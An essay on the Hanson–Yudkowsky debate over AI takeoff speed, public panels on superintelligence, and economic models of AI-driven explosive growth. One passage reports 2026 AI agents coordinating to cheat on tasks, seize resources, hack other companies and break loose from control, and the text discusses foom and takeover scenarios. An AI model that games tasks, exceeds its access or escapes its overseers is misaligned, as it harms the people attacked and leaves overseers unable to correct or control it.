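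A reader who leaned towards Hanson's side said he would change his mind if scientists agreed that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems built up a long record of becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Language models soon provided something like that record. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the same lesson applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which OpenAI combined a very simple standard design with enormous computing power and beat many specialised programs. But a trained language model consists of a short program and billions of learned numbers, and those numbers can be seen as the mass of detail that Hanson's theory requires, even though the program is simple.

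### Lumpiness

By 2019 Hanson was describing the dispute in terms of "lumpiness", meaning whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from that September, he explained why this matters for forecasts with an example in which the best guess is that human-level AI is two centuries away. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about one in 200 every year, including next year, which is high enough to worry about. If it depends on many small steps, the lucky and unlucky ones largely cancel out, so the whole process might take 10% more or less time than expected but is very unlikely to finish within five years.

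A simple calculation supports Hanson. Suppose the work consists of *n* independent steps, each with the same chance of being completed every year, and is expected to take 200 years in total. The standard deviation of the total, which is roughly how far it typically falls from its average, is then 200/√*n* years. That is 200 years for one step but only 20 for a hundred, which matches Hanson's 10%.

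However, the calculation assumes that the average is right. If the true figure is 30 years rather than 200, dividing the work into small steps will not reveal the mistake, and AI will arrive early without any large step. Small steps can also follow one another quickly.

Hanson based his estimate of at least a century, and perhaps several, on asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had advanced in twenty years. He trusted these answers more than the forty or fifty years that researchers usually gave for human-level AI. When a survey asked researchers when most people would lose their jobs, they gave dates about twice as far off, though this should happen at around the same time as human-level AI. He explained the gap with a psychological theory that people become overconfident and forget the messy details when they think about something distant and abstract, as when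 a couple is sure of a happy marriage but may be much less sure about next week.

He pointed to citations as evidence that progress is not very lumpy. In every academic field, including mathematics, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and the distribution looks the same. The best locomotives since about 1800 also improved fairly smoothly. The locomotive record is the better evidence because it measures what the machines could do, while citations measure what researchers choose to mention. A citation pattern that is identical in every field may reflect citation habits more than the size of discoveries.

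Hanson also compared the AI boom of the 2010s with earlier ones in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, people saw machines do things they had never done before and concluded that machines would soon do everything. In the 1960s, some thought that a program that could master chess could do anything. Hanson granted that AlphaGo was a lump, but said that computing had produced lumps of that size for seventy years. He recalled an analysis in which AlphaGo looked ahead of the trend for its date, but not for the amount of computing power it used.

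Hanson told AI Impacts that the most direct evidence that would change his mind would be single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, put different amounts of effort into each, and measure how much the architecture contributed. A better architecture that improved results by 10% would be useful but wouldn't let anyone take over the world, whereas a hundredfold improvement could suddenly put one team far ahead. He would also count it as evidence if the human brain turned out to differ from a chimpanzee's in its basic design, though from what he had read, the differences were modest improvements in watching, copying and talking.

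Hanson also proposed tracking automation job by job. An American database rates how automated about 800 occupations are on a five-point scale. Hanson had found that 25 ordinary characteristics of a job predicted half the variation in these ratings, that this pattern had barely changed in twenty years, and that automation had almost no effect on a job's wages or number of workers. A break in this pattern would be a sign that AI had started to matter. Hanson acknowledged that the sign would come late for anyone worried about foom, because the data cover only what firms already use and would miss a discovery that a laboratory was about to make.

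### The 2023 restatement and the debate with Shapira

In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) remarked that he no longer seemed to be part of the conversation about AI risk and that nobody in it had answered him for years. ChatGPT changed that, and in *AI risk, again*, published the following March, Hanson (2023) responded to people who said that such systems might have killed everyone. He still expected the economy to move to a much faster mode of growth some time in the next few centuries, probably because of AI. He thought the transition would last about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal machines that did not do what their owners wanted.

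He then listed what the foom scenario requires. One small venture has to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep every rival from using it while its AI explodes in ability. The AI has to manage its own huge internal organisation. It must be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool, and its goals must turn out very different from those its owners tested for. Everyone must also fail to notice in time. Hanson considered each assumption unlikely, and the combination much more unlikely.

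A reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), disputed his use of trends. It used the example of asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction. Nobody would object that past economic transitions took longer than an explosion, the reply argued, because people first work out what the bomb would do and only then decide whether the history of growth is relevant. On the list of assumptions, it held that a superintelligent AI would not need trade because it could build its own economy, and that it could easily coordinate its parts.

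Hanson objected in the comments that an AI would become superintelligent only after growing rapidly, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. He also complained that the reply rejected his way of estimating rates without offering another. That complaint was fair, because the reply gave reasons to distrust a trend but no reason to expect the growth to take weeks instead of years. Yet the example of the bomb shows that we can't tell which events a trend covers without some account of its causes.

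In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and shares Yudkowsky's fears. Hanson said that AI able to do most jobs more cheaply than people might take a hundred years, and that it was "not at all crazy" to think people would still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira preferred to judge progress by how many kinds of problem AI could handle and how well, and on that basis it looked very fast to him.

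They also disagreed about what made humans powerful. Hanson credited culture, since human brains had been large for half a million years before growth took off. He said that growth in every era so far had depended on innovation, and that spreading inventions had usually mattered more than making them. Shapira later replied that an idea would spread inside one giant AI in less than a millisecond. This reply is stronger than most because it accepts Hanson's theory. If growth depends on how quickly ideas spread, and they spread instantly among the copies of one firm's AI but slowly between firms, growth could become local to one firm. Hanson's best defence is that ideas also leak between firms, which the record so far supports.

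Most of the twelve posts Hanson published between mid-September and late October 2026 concern morality and "cultural drift", his worry that societies are changing their values without any check on whether the changes work. Only one, "Don't Other AIs" (25 September), has AI in its title. Its theme goes back at least to an April 2023 essay, excerpted by Panickssery (2023), which traced hostility to AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change. Hanson had estimated a century or more since at least 2012 and still thought a hundred years possible in 2024, but he may not think so now.

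### The 2008 claims against the record

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scored the testable predictions from the collected debate, based on whether later events would have surprised a reader of Yudkowsky or a reader of Hanson more. It gave Hanson a slight advantage.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. It grew to some 25 million statements, but the systems that overtook it did not use them. Hanson had conceded in 2011 that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong form. Yudkowsky also did better on brain emulation, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. In a March 2023 comment, Hanson wrote that he still expected emulations some day and did not recall ever denying that deep learning could scale.

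Hanson did better on whether AI projects could use each other's work. In 2008, Yudkowsky looked at the variety of AI designs and concluded that an improvement to one would rarely help another. He thought even two AIs of the same design would form concepts in what amounted to different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as cars did after a period when some ran on steam. AI designs have since converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text alike. Engineers can even average the internal numbers of two image generators derived from the same model and get a working mixture of both.

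The evidence on the importance of computing power has also favoured Hanson. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind of human ability could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI advances when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The following year, a neural network called AlexNet started the deep-learning boom, mainly because its creators ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power behind leading systems doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold. Yudkowsky has since said that researchers relied on so much hardware because they were not clever enough to do without it. That could be true, but no observation so far supports it.

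The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is mixed. AlphaGo Zero did without it, but DeepMind's program for the more complicated game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and language models learn from a large part of everything people have written. Hanson was right that civilisation's accumulated content would matter, but wrong to think that people might have to enter it by hand. A general learning method absorbed it, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's view ruled out anything like GPT-3 and that he himself had argued for such generality in 2008. He remembered using the example that people design cars without a special brain region for it, but the reviewer searched the text and did not find it.

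In 2011 Yudkowsky thought that existing AI might be about ten insights, or even one or two, away from the human level. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3, which is much closer to Hanson's view.

Several of Hanson's successes overlap. If designs converge, learned content and better methods will both pass easily between projects, so a scorecard that lists these separately overstates his lead. The review also left out forecasts of when AI would arrive, and there Hanson's later statements have fared worst. In 2019 he called experienced researchers the best guide to how far away human-level AI was, and said he would be very surprised to meet one who thought it was close. By November 2026, Paul Christiano was among those warning that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, according to the weekly newsletter issue *AI #195* (Zvi,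 2026). By Hanson's own standard, his estimate of a century or more looks far too long. His other measure, the share of jobs that machines do, still gives him some support, because people still do most jobs.

The race between companies has gone much as Hanson expected. In 2008 he doubted that the leader in a race to build emulations could be much more than a year ahead, and the leads in AI have been shorter than that. Zvi reports that OpenAI's newest model equals Anthropic's on one broad index of ability and trails it by three points on another, and Google released new models at about the same time. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind the leaders.

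The closest thing to a sudden private advantage came in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), a review of the year after the book of that name, reports that by March Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. Anthropic had not set out to build this ability. By July, agents at OpenAI were breaking into other companies, so Anthropic did not hold the advantage for long, which fits Hanson's view of competition. But the same events undermine two items on his 2023 list. The agents coordinated with one another to cheat on tasks and gain resources, which a mere tool would not do. They had begun to break loose in May, and OpenAI did not give the public even a partial account until the end of July.

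### Claims still untested

Neither man's central prediction has had a real test. Hanson's predicted growth mode, in which the economy doubles every few months, has not begun. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI to design its own molecular factories and supply itself without human industry, and no AI has done either. Yudkowsky always placed the jump at the point where an AI does most of the work of improving itself, so years of close competition before that point are only modest evidence against him.

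This evidence has some weight because it shows how quickly discoveries leak while people do the research. But a three-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate, and rivals would have to copy the leader's work ten times as fast to stay equally close.

Yudkowsky still uses the example of Go. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, cites AlphaGo Zero as a sign that AI will not stay at the human level for long, and predicts that systems with human-level generality will lead quickly to superintelligence. Hanson's 2014 objection does not conflict with the first claim, because he could accept that every leading company's AI will quickly surpass human ability and still deny that one company's AI will quickly surpass all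 the others.

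## Public panels on superintelligence, 2009–2026

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their blog, each could object to the other's wording and start again the next day. On a public panel, the organisers choose the question and the speakers beforehand, and each speaker gets only a few minutes at a time. Six panels from 2009 to 2026, none of which included Hanson, illustrate how much the organisers' choices affect the discussion.

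### The AAAI panel, 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, among them Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Nearly all were computer scientists. David Parkes and Michael Wellman did research on auctions and markets, but nobody came from an economics department.

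AAAI asked the panel's members to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", so they started from other people's fears and had no particular forecast to accept or reject. After months of discussion by email and phone, nineteen of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. That July, six members presented highlights in a one-hour public session at IJCAI (2009), the main international AI conference, in Pasadena.

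In August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The group suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The report gives little explanation for this comfort. It comes closest when it compares AI with biology in 1975. Biologists had suddenly gained the power to alter genes and had just halted some experiments, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own scientists called somewhat disappointing.

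Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and to distinguish different kinds. This was good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the reassurance, because people who haven't agreed on what an event would be can't say much about how unlikely it is. The sceptics may have meant a runaway lasting hours, a decade of accelerating progress, or both, and they gave no probabilities or dates that would help to show which.

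Hanson had also doubted a sudden runaway by one project, so he and the panel may have agreed on that point. But he did expect machine intelligence and an economy that doubled every month, which would surely count as a radical outcome. In 2009, then, an economist took seriously a future that leading AI researchers advised the public not to expect.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, the mood had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Nothing in his account suggests that Yudkowsky's arguments about feedback had persuaded them. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the panel, still rejected the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015),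 he complained that people wrote as if researchers were piling up a substance called "Smartonium" that would explode once there was enough of it in one place.

### The ITIF panel, 2015

On 30 June 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, held a panel titled *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* In the invitation, ITIF listed that year's films about murderous machines and asked, "But is the sky really falling?" This wording suggests that ITIF was not a neutral host.

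The five speakers were more varied than the AAAI panel's members. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon were AI researchers, and Veloso had served on the AAAI panel. Ronald Arkin was a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president and a specialist in innovation policy, came closest to representing economics. According to Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, Russell sat on the board of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, and both he and Veloso had grants from it.

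The audience did not vote, but ITIF summarised the panellists' answers in *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). Soares thought AI could be catastrophic if people handled it badly. Russell said the outcome would depend on what society did beforehand, and that it would be hard to give machines the right goals because people disagree about values. Veloso thought the benefits of most technologies outweigh the risks, but wanted more money for research on safeguards. Arkin preferred to discuss AI in terms of the particular problems people would use it for. Atkinson agreed that work on safety should begin, but warned that talk of doomsday could cut off research funding or provoke a backlash that stopped progress.

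A speaker who calls superintelligence a threat is judging both that it may well come and that it may well do harm. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 1% chance of causing a disaster if it does, while another gives it a 1% chance of arriving and a 90% chance of causing a disaster if it does. Both put the overall risk at 0.9%, so they could give the same answer to ITIF's question, but only the first should expect an economic upheaval within a lifetime. Fisher and Severini point out that whether AGI would transform society comes logically before whether the change would be good or bad, but that people tend to skip the first question because the second attracts more attention.

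The ITIF speakers disagreed about when superhuman machines would appear, with estimates ranging from 5 to 150 years. ITIF called this a slight disagreement and did not record who gave which figure. The difference matters a great deal to anyone planning a pension system or a power grid.

Atkinson's warning about funding was a claim about politics and could be true whether or not superintelligence is coming. A year later, in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, Atkinson (2016) listed fears of superintelligence among the myths about AI and urged policymakers to support AI development.

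### Asilomar, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers to Asilomar for a conference on beneficial AI. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) reproduces the programme. One afternoon session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", and its main panel discussed the question "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" The nine panellists were the AI researchers Selman, Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google; the philosophers Bostrom and Chalmers; the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn; and the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris.

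The speakers also had to answer "yes", "no" or "it's complicated" to whether superintelligence was likely. All nine said yes, though Musk first pretended to disagree. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) concluded from this that only the timing was still debated.

That conclusion does not follow from nine people's answers, especially when the organisers had chosen them to discuss what happens after success. The organisers had asked a different panel that morning whether human-level AI would come at all. That panel included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, and only Hassabis sat on both. The afternoon speakers could also say yes without naming a date, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2040 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2400.

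For the same reason, the vote does not contradict the AAAI verdict. Selman could doubt in 2009 that AI would improve itself explosively and still think in 2017 that ordinary research would eventually produce superintelligence. The vote and the verdict differ mostly in what AI researchers were willing to discuss in public.

Three days earlier, a workshop for the institute's grant recipients had included a panel on the question "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?", which was close to what Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated. This was a much better question because it separated speed from harm and allowed a speaker to reject the premise. Selman spoke again, along with Katja Grace of the forecasting project AI Impacts and the computer scientist Toby Walsh, but no economist did.

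Economists took part in the Asilomar conference. Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT helped to organise it and gave one of the opening talks. Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University spoke on a panel about AI and the economy with Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT, and two technology executives. They discussed how automation could increase prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose. The superintelligence panel took place the next day and included none of these speakers. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) does not list Hanson, although Yudkowsky and Shulman both attended.

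Economists also separated the two professions at their own meetings. At NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* conference in Toronto that September, the economists Susan Athey, Austan Goolsbee and Lawrence Summers discussed policy in the afternoon, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov formed a panel at dinner. At both conferences, members of the two professions could listen to each other without having to respond. As a result, nobody on the superintelligence panel was responsible for asking how fast companies would adopt such machines, what would remain scarce, or why competitors would not catch up.

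### The Munk Debate, 2023

Seven months after ChatGPT appeared, four AI experts debated in front of a sold-out concert hall in Toronto. The motion in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who worked on AI, argued for it. LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

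Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. In that vote, 64% still supported the motion and 36% opposed it. LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against the motion, won because the rules award the debate to the side that gains votes.

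The swing of three points is too small to mean much. If 500 people replied by email, chance could easily have moved the result by four points in either direction, and those who replied may have differed from those who did not. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net change, which would be the same if 20% had moved one way and 17% the other.

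A vote on the motion is also weak evidence of how large the voter thinks the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might vote for the motion because 1% seems frighteningly high, or against it because a 99% chance of survival seems reassuring. In a summary of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) reported that Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at about one in 100 million. Both numbers are greater than zero, so the speakers could all have agreed that AI poses *some* existential threat. An earlier Munk motion had called the quest for true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time", which at least required voters to compare it with other dangers.

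LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side but disagreed about superhuman AI, a difference the audience could not express with a vote. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. LeCun thought superhuman AI would come, but that people would build it deliberately and could make it safe. In The Hub's transcript he says that its arrival is "not going to be an event" and calls the idea of a machine that leaps past humanity when someone switches it on "science fiction". His view is close to Hanson's on the speed of takeoff, and closer to Bengio's than to Mitchell's on whether superintelligence is possible.

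Von Wendt, an attentive viewer, confused the chance of superintelligence with the chance of disaster, an easy mistake when a motion combines the two. He first listed 10–50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was an estimate for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Von Wendt openly favoured Bengio and Tegmark, and he tried to explain why their arguments, which he thought were better, had not won more votes. He suspected that Mitchell's dismissive manner had made LeCun seem moderate, and that familiar lines such as "people have always been afraid of technology" were easier to follow than arguments about an AI's goals. He called this highly speculative. A reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had simply made the better points. There is no record of why people voted as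 they did, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

### IJCAI in Montreal, 2025

On 22 August 2025 IJCAI returned to the subject of its 2009 session with a panel called *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)?* At the 2009 session, in Pasadena, AI researchers had reported on a study that advised calm. The speakers in 2025 were Bengio; Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds, who works on how machines reason about space; Rina Dechter of the University of California, Irvine, who works on automated reasoning; and Heng Ji of the University of Illinois, who works on language processing. Again, none was an economist. The organisers promised "clear points of disagreement" on timelines, definitions and milestones, but their announcement includes no vote or summary of the answers.

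Anyone who answers "how far?" with a number accepts that AI is on the way to superintelligence. A sceptic can only dispute the question, which takes up speaking time and sounds evasive. Organisers can build even stronger assumptions into a panel's advertising. The World Science Festival advertised a panel that included LeCun by suggesting that an AGI might need "only seconds" to surpass people at everything else, an idea that LeCun called science fiction in Toronto.

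The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a more radical objection at Davos in January 2026. In the transcript of Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), he calls the question of when AI will reach human level "ridiculous", like asking when aeroplanes will finally be like birds. The comparison works against vague talk of "levels", but some questions about dates are still meaningful, such as when aeroplanes first flew faster than any bird. One can likewise ask when machines will be able to do a given job more cheaply than a person, which is the version of the question that economists need.

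Asking about AGI and superintelligence in a single question also makes the takeoff between them easy to overlook. One researcher might expect AGI in twenty years and superintelligence a month later, while another might expect AGI in three years and superintelligence decades after that. If each gives one number, the audience will think the second forecast is more alarming.

### Davos, January 2026

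The World Economic Forum held a panel called "The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?" at its 2025 annual meeting in Davos. The most prominent AI session at the 2026 meeting was called "The Day After AGI". Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and remarked at the start that the title was getting slightly ahead of things.

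According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator first asked whether Amodei stood by his forecast of a year before, that by 2026 or 2027 a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields. Amodei thought it would prove roughly right. He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to speed up the development of their successors, and thought they might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. He said chip manufacturing and training time would slow the process, but he found it hard to see how it could take more than a few years. Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He pointed out that a computer can check code and mathematics, whereas checking a result in chemistry may require an experiment, and he thought AI still could not come up with good questions and theories of its own.

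Minton Beddoes then raised the point on which Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed. She asked whether AI would "close the loop" by improving itself, so that the winner took everything, or whether it would be a more normal technology that let followers catch up. Hassabis replied that it would not be a normal technology, but that nobody yet knew whether the loop would close fully, since robots and other hardware might slow it down. He did not say whether followers could catch up. Minton Beddoes moved on to an essay that Amodei was writing, and neither guest returned to the question. An economist on the panel might have insisted on an answer, since the two guests ran competing companies and had good reason to have thought about it.

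She also presented the economists' case on jobs. The studies she had seen found no clear effect of AI on employment and attributed the rise in American unemployment to excessive hiring after the pandemic. Hassabis expected new jobs to replace the lost ones for about five years, but thought nobody could know what would happen after AGI. Amodei stood by his warning that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years. He granted that workers had adapted when farming and then factory work declined, but feared this change would come too fast. An interviewer can raise such findings, but she has to let her guests speak and can't defend a model of her own.

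Hassabis later said he was constantly surprised that more professional economists were not working on what would happen after AGI. Some were, and the organisers could have invited one of them. Academic seminars, such as one at Stanford in October 2025 on AI and economic growth, have given economists a larger role than any of the six panels did.

The widest disagreement at Davos was between Amodei and Hassabis, who shared a stage, and LeCun, who had left Meta to start his own company and spoke at a separate venue. As Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, LeCun said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Amodei and Hassabis both expected AI to reach that level and differed by a few years on when, so someone who watched only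 their conversation would have thought that the experts broadly agreed.

### Performance and the public record

Defenders of panels can point out that few people read growth models or blog debates, and that speakers on a stage commit themselves in public. At Davos, for example, Minton Beddoes could hold both guests to what they had said in Paris in 2025 because she had chaired that conversation too. Predictions made on stage can also be checked later. One viewer of the Toronto panel noted LeCun's prediction that language models would soon be obsolete, and two and a half years later Kahn wrote that they still underlay all the leading systems. Bengio told the Toronto audience that he had long thought superintelligence was far away and had changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. That gave them better evidence than a slogan would have, because people rarely gain anything by admitting an earlier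 mistake.

The record of what panelists said is often poor. ITIF did not say who had predicted 5 years and who 150. Kahn wrote that Amodei had told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In his conversation with Hassabis, Amodei had said that models "might" be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of that work. He may have made a stronger claim elsewhere in Davos, but anyone checking the forecast in 2027 will judge it differently depending on which version they read.

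The complaint that panels reward performance is harder to prove, because nobody has shown how the same audiences would have voted after reading the arguments, but the incentives are plain enough. Organisers want famous people who disagree entertainingly, and a six-minute opening statement leaves no time to explain why a parameter in a growth model might be above or below one. Speakers also have interests to protect, whether they run AI companies, seek grants for safety research or lobby for technology firms.

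Organisers could fix some of these faults with little effort. Before the discussion, they could ask each speaker for separate probabilities that superintelligence arrives by a given year, that it follows AGI within twelve months, that world output then doubles within a year, and that the result is a catastrophe. They could then publish each speaker's answers by name. Forecasting studies already work roughly like this, and they give participants weeks rather than minutes to reply to one another.

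## Besiroglu and Clancy: would AI make economic growth explode?

In the spring of 2023, Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy debated in writing whether AI would make economic growth explode, a question the panels had mostly skipped. Besiroglu was a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, reviews academic research on innovation. Their dialogue, *The Great Inflection?*, appeared in the magazine *Asterisk* that June.

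They assumed that advanced AI existed and could do most or all of the work people do, including running companies and designing experiments. They then debated what would happen to growth, not when such AI would arrive. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average of about 2% per person, or roughly 20% a year, for ten years or more. This was a lower threshold than Davidson's 30%. Clancy noted that a decade at that rate would contain about ninety years of ordinary progress.

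Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65%, and Clancy at 10% to 20%. Clancy still thought somewhat faster growth was pretty likely, as he wrote in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, his note announcing the dialogue. He proposed that the two meet again once output per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

### Why AI workers could make growth accelerate

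Besiroglu began with the economist Paul Romer's insight that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Everyone can use Maxwell's equations, while a building only has room for so many people. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can copy every factory and office and double its output. It will also have twice as many researchers, and everyone can use what they discover, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

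For most of history, a larger population had more ideas, and the better methods that resulted fed a still larger population. In Besiroglu's account, this loop produced the long acceleration of world output. The loop weakened in the twentieth century because population can grow by only a few percent a year, however much a society invests. But investment can buy more computer chips. If a program running on chips can do a worker's job, a growing economy can expand its workforce by buying chips, and the larger workforce makes the economy grow faster.

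Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, expressed the argument in two equations. Let *Y* be output and *A* the productivity that comes from ideas. Let *K* be everything that investment can build, including the computers that run AI workers. Then

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*φ*)

The second, the idea-production equation, gives the percentage growth rate of productivity when the economy spends *R* on research, with *c* as a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research speeds up discovery, and *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If research spending grows at a steady rate, productivity ends up growing at *λ*/*φ* times that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu took a value of 0.32 for *λ*/*φ* in the American economy from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At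 that value, research spending that grows by 10% a year raises productivity by only 3.2% a year.

This return is low, but it is enough to make growth accelerate. Suppose that output, research and *K* all grow by 10% a year, and that *β* is 1, so that doubling *K* doubles output. Output then grows by about 13%, with 10% coming from the extra machines and AI workers and about 3% from better ideas. Since output is growing faster than 10%, investment can too. The same happens at any other steady rate, so growth keeps accelerating. In general, this requires *λ*/*φ* + *β* to exceed 1, which it does whenever *β* is above 0.68.

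Today's economy does not meet this condition, because investment cannot produce more people. If buildings and machines have a weight *β* of one third in production, the sum is only about 0.65, and growth fades unless the number of workers or researchers keeps rising. AI that replaces labour raises *β* to about one. Electricity and computers did not raise *β* in this way, and Besiroglu says this is why they transformed daily life but left the growth rate at 2%.

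Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that growth could reach 30% a year without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. By a middle estimate of how much computing a human brain does, the hardware to match one brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. If AI software used hardware as efficiently as the brain does, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by 30% a year. The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. If the brain does ten times as much computing, each AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest its entire output. Hardware prices had been halving every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in about eight years. The calculation leaves out robots, which AI workers would need for any physical job.

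### Bottlenecks

Clancy accepted that the growth models imply all this, but he doubted that AI would take over every task. He used a simple model of invention to show why this matters. Inventing something takes many different tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do half of the tasks instantly and the people who used to do them stop working, invention is no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If those people instead retrain and help with the remaining tasks, invention takes half the time.

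Now suppose that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, but each remaining task needs 1% more work because discoveries get harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2% a year through decades of automation, much as it did in the twentieth century.

Clancy adapted this model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), in which Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. In their model, the "elasticity of substitution" measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, extra output of one task is useless without more of the others, as on Clancy's assembly line. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Aghion, Jones and Jones considered values below one the natural case, because most products need some of every task.

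Suppose ten equally important tasks each produce one unit, and the elasticity is 0.5. Total output is the harmonic mean of the ten amounts, which is also how a driver's average speed over ten equal stretches of road is calculated. If AI makes five of the tasks free and unlimited, output doubles, just as the average speed would double if five stretches took no time. If the workers from those five tasks all move to the other five, they double the amount produced there, and output quadruples. If nine tasks become free and unlimited, output rises to 10 times its original level when no workers move and 100 times when they all move to the remaining task.

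The same formula gives very different results at other elasticities. The table shows how many times output multiplies.

| Elasticity | Half free, workers stay put | Half free, workers move | Nine tenths free, workers stay put | Nine tenths free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 | 215 | 2,150 |

All of these gains are finite, because total output is limited as long as even one task still needs people. But Besiroglu argued that AI could raise output ten to a hundred times even if a quarter of all tasks stayed human, and that this would count as explosive growth if it happened within a few decades. A hundredfold gain takes less than 18 years at 30% annual growth, about 25 years at 20%, and about 80 years at 6%.

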